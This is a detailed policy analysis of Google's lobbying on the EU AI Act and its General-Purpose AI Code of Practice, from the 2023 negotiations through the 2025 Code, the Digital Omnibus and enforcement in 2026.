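The percentages are good evidence that industry had far more access than civil society, but weaker evidence of what that access achieved. The "industry" category can include opposing interests. A publisher that wanted AI companies to disclose their training data would count as industry, just as Google does. The figures for Parliament also don't fit a simple account of industry influence. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before the June vote, and Parliament then adopted binding duties that Google opposed. Corporate Europe Observatory replies, in effect, that Parliament had already retreated by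 dropping the high-risk label. That is true, though members such as Voss had their own reasons for opposing the label.

### What the Act requires of Google's models

The final Act went back to the term "general-purpose AI model" and set two levels of duties. Every provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the authorities on request;
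- give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who opt out of having their work used for training;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴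 operations, which is under the threshold, but doubling the parameters would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, which includes trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act left much of the detail to the Code of Practice.

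Google had set out what it wanted in papers it sent to member states in September and October 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the papers from the Swedish government. It's reasonable to assume that Google told the Commission much the same.

| Subject | What Google asked for | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which models have duties | Only the most capable, and only when used for high-risk purposes | All GPAI models, whatever their use, with partial exemptions for open source |
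| Extra tier for advanced models | None | Extra duties, presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |
| Training data and copyright | No disclosure duty, as "unnecessary and difficult to implement" | A public summary and a copyright policy |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Only for deep fakes | Chatbots must tell users, unless it is obvious; generated text needs a machine-readable mark |
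| Environmental impact | Objected to reporting it | Energy use goes into the technical documentation, which need not be public |

Google's September paper accepted a focus on the most capable models, and its October paper rejected a special tier for them. The two positions can be reconciled because in September Google wanted duties to depend on both a model's capability and its use, while the tier would have applied because of capability alone. Google compared this to regulating the details of how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. The comparison is not entirely fair to the final text, since evaluating a finished model is much closer to a crash test than to inspecting the factory.

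Google lost on most of these points, and the extra tier was probably the most important. Google announced its first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, the day the last round of talks began. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the largest, Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, five times the threshold.

Google had more success with the demand it had pressed since its July 2022 paper. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, and a company that turns one into a recruitment tool must put that tool through the high-risk checks. But Google has to give that company documentation, which its 2022 position would have left to voluntary cooperation or contracts.

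### Whether lobbying weakened the law

The Act is weaker than Parliament's June text in at least two ways. Parliament wanted providers of all foundation models to deal with foreseeable risks, whereas the Act limits that duty to models with systemic risk. The Act also lets those providers do the testing themselves, although Parliament had wanted independent experts involved and the negotiators had considered outside audits. The Act is still much stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no duties for foundation models, and the codes of conduct the three governments wanted.

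Industry also gained an exemption from the high-risk rules. A company whose system falls into a high-risk category can decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk, if it documents and registers the decision. Parliament's legal service criticised the draft version for giving producers too much discretion. The exemption is a better example of a weakened law than the rules on foundation models, but *Byte by byte* quotes complaints about the high-risk categories from Uber, Snap and Spotify, not Google.

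During the December talks, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* called the three governments' opposition "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". It cited the chief executives' visits and the 86 per cent figure as evidence, but both mainly concern access to the Commission, which was not blocking the rules.

The study doesn't include a response to its findings from Google or the Commission. Google said publicly that spring that it would keep working with the EU to understand its concerns. Breton responded to the suspicion that companies could choose their rules by saying that "in Europe, it's not pick-and-choose". Neither mentioned the meeting counts in these statements.

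The French start-up Mistral AI is a likelier explanation for France's position. It was founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within weeks and opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with access to President Macron, was a founding adviser to the company and ran its EU relations. He wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped start an open letter against the rules that 150 European companies signed. According to Social Europe, Aleph Alpha put similar pressure on the German government.

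Mistral had ties to Google through its co-founder Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind, and its investor Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. These ties are not evidence that Google directed Mistral's lobbying, and Mistral had its own commercial reasons to oppose the rules. The compute threshold also suited Mistral, a company of eighteen people, much better than it suited Google.

In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) argues at length that Mistral was important. According to Wang, EU lawmakers resisted the multinationals until June 2023 and gave way only when local companies lobbied through their own governments, which trusted them more. The timing is consistent with this, but Wang overstates how far the lawmakers gave way, writing that the deal merely encouraged self-regulation for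 most general-purpose models. The deal's binding duties on copyright and training data apply to providers of those models too.

Padeiro, whose dissertation covers Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, concludes that the final Act "reflected precisely their preferences". This seems inconsistent with the table above and with the interviewees who said that the companies did not get everything. Padeiro also credits the companies' joint lobbying with the Act's risk-based approach, which the Commission had already proposed in April 2021. The interviews are more convincing on the narrower subject of transparency rules. Two national representatives said that lobbying had made these rules more flexible, with exceptions to protect intellectual property, and Google had been especially vocal about the cost of strict rules. The adopted Act does protect trade secrets in the documentation that providers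 hand over, which is consistent with both Google's arguments and the representatives' accounts.

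## Late 2024 to 2026: the Code of Practice, Google's signature and what followed

The AI Act says little about how providers of GPAI models should meet their duties. The Commission's new AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to work out the details in a Code of Practice, and they began work in September 2024. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), published by Euronews, reported that about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. Providers also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups.

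The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and a third on 11 March 2025. The *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that "significant updates will likely occur" and that some passages might be unchanged only because the experts had not yet turned to them. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, ten weeks after the 2 May deadline.

The final Code has three chapters, which serve Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, according to *AI Act* (2025) by the law firm Heuking. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and the one on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

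- **Transparency:** providers keep up-to-date documentation on their models for regulators and for companies that want to build on them.
- **Copyright:** providers adopt a policy on the material they collect for training, which includes respecting the wishes of rightsholders who opt out.
- **Safety and security:** providers write a framework for managing systemic risk and apply it before major decisions, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. They identify the risks and decide whether they are "acceptable", as the Dutch organisation ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains.

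Signing the code is voluntary. According to Kroet, in *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*, signatories can expect more legal certainty, while other providers can expect more inspections. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act, but it can demonstrate compliance in another way.

### Google's meetings with the Commission

Press reports, released documents and a Commission announcement mention four meetings, though the two in January 2025 may be the same one.

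| Date | Commission side | Subject | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Not named | The drafting of the Code | Google's complaint, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory |
| 30 January 2025 | Commissioner Šefčovič and Gabriela Kečkéšová | Not stated in the request | Minutes released to Bank |
| Between December 2024 and early March 2025, in Paris | Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner | Possibly AI | Euronews report |
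| Probably May 2025, in Silicon Valley | Virkkunen | Not stated | Announcement of a planned meeting with Google's chief executive |

Only the first meeting has a confirmed link to the Code. There, Google "raised concerns about the process" and complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. The quotations presumably come from the Commission's minutes and, if so, show the kind of detail a one-line log entry leaves out.

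Euronews reported the Paris meeting in an article on Virkkunen's first 100 days in office, which said that "some" of her talks with companies had been about AI. Her cabinet had separately registered 96 meetings by then. The announcement of her American trip, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in the United States for high-level meetings*, mentions a speech on Europe's AI future but gives no agenda for the meeting with Google. None of these accounts mentions anyone from Google DeepMind.

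The real number of meetings is almost certainly higher. Technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. It draws on an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, and the totals match the "three lobbying meetings a day" that the two groups advertised, counting working days. AI rules and the Code were often on the agenda, but the 146 meetings cover all subjects. Nor is the figure evidence of a rise since 2023, when there were 97 meetings on AI, because the log has also included heads of unit's meetings since January 2025. MLex reported that Amazon met Commission officials more often than any other company.

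### What Google objected to

Early in 2025 Google cast doubt on whether it would sign the Code of Practice. Google and Meta criticised the draft, and about a week later, at the Paris AI summit in February, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

Google's detailed objections are easier to find in German records than in EU ones, because Germany's lobby register publishes the papers that companies send to the government and parliament. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) records that Google's German subsidiary sent six papers on the Code to three federal ministries and to members of the Bundestag between October 2024 and February 2025. Google probably made similar arguments to the Commission, though the papers do not prove this.

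One of the papers, the seven-page *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, objects to individual measures in the second draft. It is a joint text by unnamed model providers, who warned that individual companies' views might go further, so not every sentence is necessarily Google's own priority. Google also filed a shorter *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, sent to the finance ministry, and a one-page German note for members of the Bundestag, *AI Act Code of Practice*. All three make the same basic complaint, that the experts were using the Code to add duties that the Act does not contain. The summary mentions ideas that lawmakers had "debated and rejected".

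On 30 July 2025 Google announced that it would sign the Code. In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals "than where it began". He still had three reservations: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Google signed without opting out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025), so the reservations don't reduce its commitments. Walker did not say which provisions he meant, but the February papers allow a reasonable guess.

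### Copyright

EU law lets developers copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. The second draft gave much more detail than the AI Act on how to comply with that law. It would have required signatories to check the copyright status of datasets obtained from others, ensure they had lawful access to protected works, and avoid training on content from known piracy sites.

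In the joint paper, the providers objected that the first two measures "reverse" the burden of proof, because a developer would have to show compliance before anyone accused it. They also argued that the AI Office would become a copyright regulator, and that only courts should interpret copyright law. They accepted the aim on piracy but wanted exceptions, for instance to train a system that detects piracy sites.

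The experts gave way on much of this. Under the second draft, a company buying a private dataset would have sought assurances that the seller complied with EU copyright law. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the seller's web crawlers had obeyed the Robot Exclusion Protocol, a file listing what crawlers should leave alone on a website. Google had asked for "reasonable efforts" on this point in its summary.

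In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the expert chairs defended the copyright section on the grounds that the AI Act already requires providers to "put in place" a copyright policy, and the measures specify what that means. This is a good answer to the claim that the Code had no legal basis, though it doesn't settle whether any of the measures go further than copyright law.

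By July, the complaint was much weaker. The think tank Bruegel criticised the final Code because its copyright measures apply only to training data scraped from the web and are more lenient on data that third parties collect. The German authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht thought the opt-out rules far too lax. Its *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice* (2025) called the reliance on the Robot Exclusion Protocol outdated and asked for a binding list of other methods. Google still had grounds to object, because signatories must keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites and name a contact for rightsholders' complaints. The providers had questioned the value of such a contact.

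### Slower approvals

The Act does not require providers to get official approval before releasing a GPAI model. Walker was probably thinking of the work signatories must do before release, especially having outside evaluators assess systemic risks.

In its summary, Google said that mandatory outside assessments would create "bottlenecks". In the joint paper, the providers wanted these assessments to be optional, and encouraged only when a company both lacked the expertise to assess the model itself and could not show that the model posed no more risk than those already on the EU market. They also objected to repeating evaluations every six months and proposed repeating them only after a material change to the model.

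The final Code still requires outside evaluation, but it exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe and providers that search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exemption deals fairly directly with the bottleneck, since a shortage of evaluators doesn't have to delay a release.

The Code's defenders can also reply that the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, so some of the delay comes from the law. Using an outside evaluator takes time, but a company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in finding it safe. Google's objection to the six-month cycle was stronger. Re-testing a model that hasn't changed may reveal little, although people can discover new ways to misuse an old model.

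### Trade secrets

Documentation was one of two kinds of disclosure that worried the providers. Under the Code's second draft, they were to report parameter counts, hardware and energy use, and describe each stage of training. They proposed giving broad ranges instead of exact figures, and a general statement about testing instead of full results.

The other was access for outside evaluators. "White-box" access lets an evaluator examine a model's internal workings, while access through an API, the interface ordinary developers use, only lets them send inputs and read the outputs. The providers called the draft's demand for deeper access "a red line", because it could expose the model to theft. That concern is reasonable, since a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original. But some dangerous behaviour may be hard to find from outputs alone.

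The experts simplified the documentation duties in later drafts and put them into a standard form. Most of the information in the form goes to the AI Office or national authorities on request, and the Act obliges them to keep trade secrets confidential. This is the main answer to Walker, though it applies less well to outside evaluators, who are not public officials. Google had also complained about the public summary of training data, but the Act requires that summary whether or not Google signed the Code, and the AI Office wrote the template for it separately.

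### Meta and xAI

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development of advanced models in Europe, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the rest "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

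Google's criticism was close to theirs, but it signed, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Chatham House attributes such signatures to companies' wish to avoid the risk of non-compliance and reputational damage. That seems right for Google, which already had many other disputes with the Commission and little to gain from another.

### "Coded for Privileged Access"

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, their study of the drafting, on 30 April 2025, before the Code was final. It relies on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on lobby papers that companies had sent to member states. Its main finding is that model providers had "structural advantages".

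The evidence of unequal access is strong. Fifteen American companies, including Google, made up nearly half of a reported invitation list for the provider workshops. Around 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said they never received the minutes the organisers had promised. In the larger meetings, these participants could not unmute themselves and instead submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

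Google was right in its January complaint that model developers were a small minority of the participants, but those developers had a channel that most participants did not.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Euronews that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave a better defence when he told the researchers that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all.

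The study is less convincing about what Google achieved. Its best example is "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which the second draft listed as a systemic risk that providers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for this assessment to be optional, and the third draft made it optional. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies coordinated their positions and "got their way".

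The providers did coordinate, and the joint paper in the German register probably explains how. It contains the same request about discrimination and phrases on copyright that the study quotes from Google's and Microsoft's papers. But the providers also mention in it that the chairs had already asked participants whether to remove discrimination from the list. The experts were considering the change before they read this answer, so the sequence of drafts can't show that Google caused it.

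The companies argued, as Google had since 2022, that the risk depends on how someone uses a model. This argument is still weak when the bias comes from the training data.

Communia, which campaigns for wider access to culture and has little in common with the authors' groups, agreed that the copyright chapter had become weaker, writing that the experts had "toned down" its ambitions "quite a bit" (Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025)). It also saw improvements for open-source developers, so not every change favoured the largest companies.

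The study also looks at the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had worked with Google Cloud, Intellera's owner Accenture was a Google partner, and the think tank CEPS had Google as a corporate member. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments. Summaries can affect what the drafters notice, but the researchers found no example of one that favoured Google. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

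### The letters to Virkkunen

When The Irish Times asked for Virkkunen's correspondence with Google, Meta and Amazon, Roberto Viola, the head of her department, refused in a decision of 6 May 2025. He argued that the letters contained the companies' positions and views, and that releasing them could "undermine their commercial interests". The newspaper appealed and received the letters a year after its first request, as it recounts in *The European Commission does not want you to read this article*.

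Google's letter turned out to be bland, and nothing the newspaper quotes from it looks commercially sensitive. Walker assured Virkkunen that Google was "deeply committed" to Europe, pointed to its data centre in Finland, her home country, and offered to discuss the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The newspaper quotes remarks on AI from Meta's and Amazon's letters but none from Walker's. Viola's reasoning matters more than the letter, because lobbying letters almost always contain a company's positions and views, so it could apply to nearly any of them. A Commission spokesman replied that the institution releases documents in nearly 80 per cent of cases.

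### The Digital Omnibus and enforcement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the AI Act and several data laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the proposals article by article with what technology companies and their associations had requested. They concluded that the Commission had adopted key messages from "Google, Microsoft, Meta and their many lobby organisations". They also reported that, a few days after the Omnibus was launched, Google France's head of public affairs joined a dinner hosted by six far-right French members of Parliament. The Business and Human Rights Centre's page *EU*, which collects companies' replies to such allegations, lists no response from Google.

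A close match between a request and a proposal is a reason to suspect influence, but governments and European companies also wanted simpler rules. Google supported the general aim. In its entry in the German register, Lobbyregister's *Google Germany GmbH* (2026), it asks for existing digital laws to be simplified in preference to new ones. But it opposed at least one part of the package, a clause that would have moved users' consent to personalised services into the browser. Google sided with publishers and retailers against that clause in a 2026 letter in the same register.

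The Council gave the AI Act amendments final approval on 29 June 2026. They ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and give providers a grace period until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). None of the changes the article describes loosens the duties for GPAI models. Google signed a second code, on marking AI-generated content, in July 2026. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) again expressed reservations, this time warning that too many overlapping labels could confuse people.

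The largest change for Google is probably who supervises it. The Commission is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, with some exceptions such as law enforcement, and AI built into very large platforms. That covers AI features in Google Search and YouTube. Google will deal mostly with one regulator instead of many national ones, which may suit it, but that regulator can inspect it, fine it and impose daily penalties.

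The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026. That October, it published draft rules on access to evidence and time limits, as it was still preparing the procedure for its new powers over AI systems. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine under the draft, and that certain investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. The consultation closed on 9 November, and adoption was planned by the end of the year. The Commission does not seem to have announced any fine against Google under the AI Act by early December 2026.
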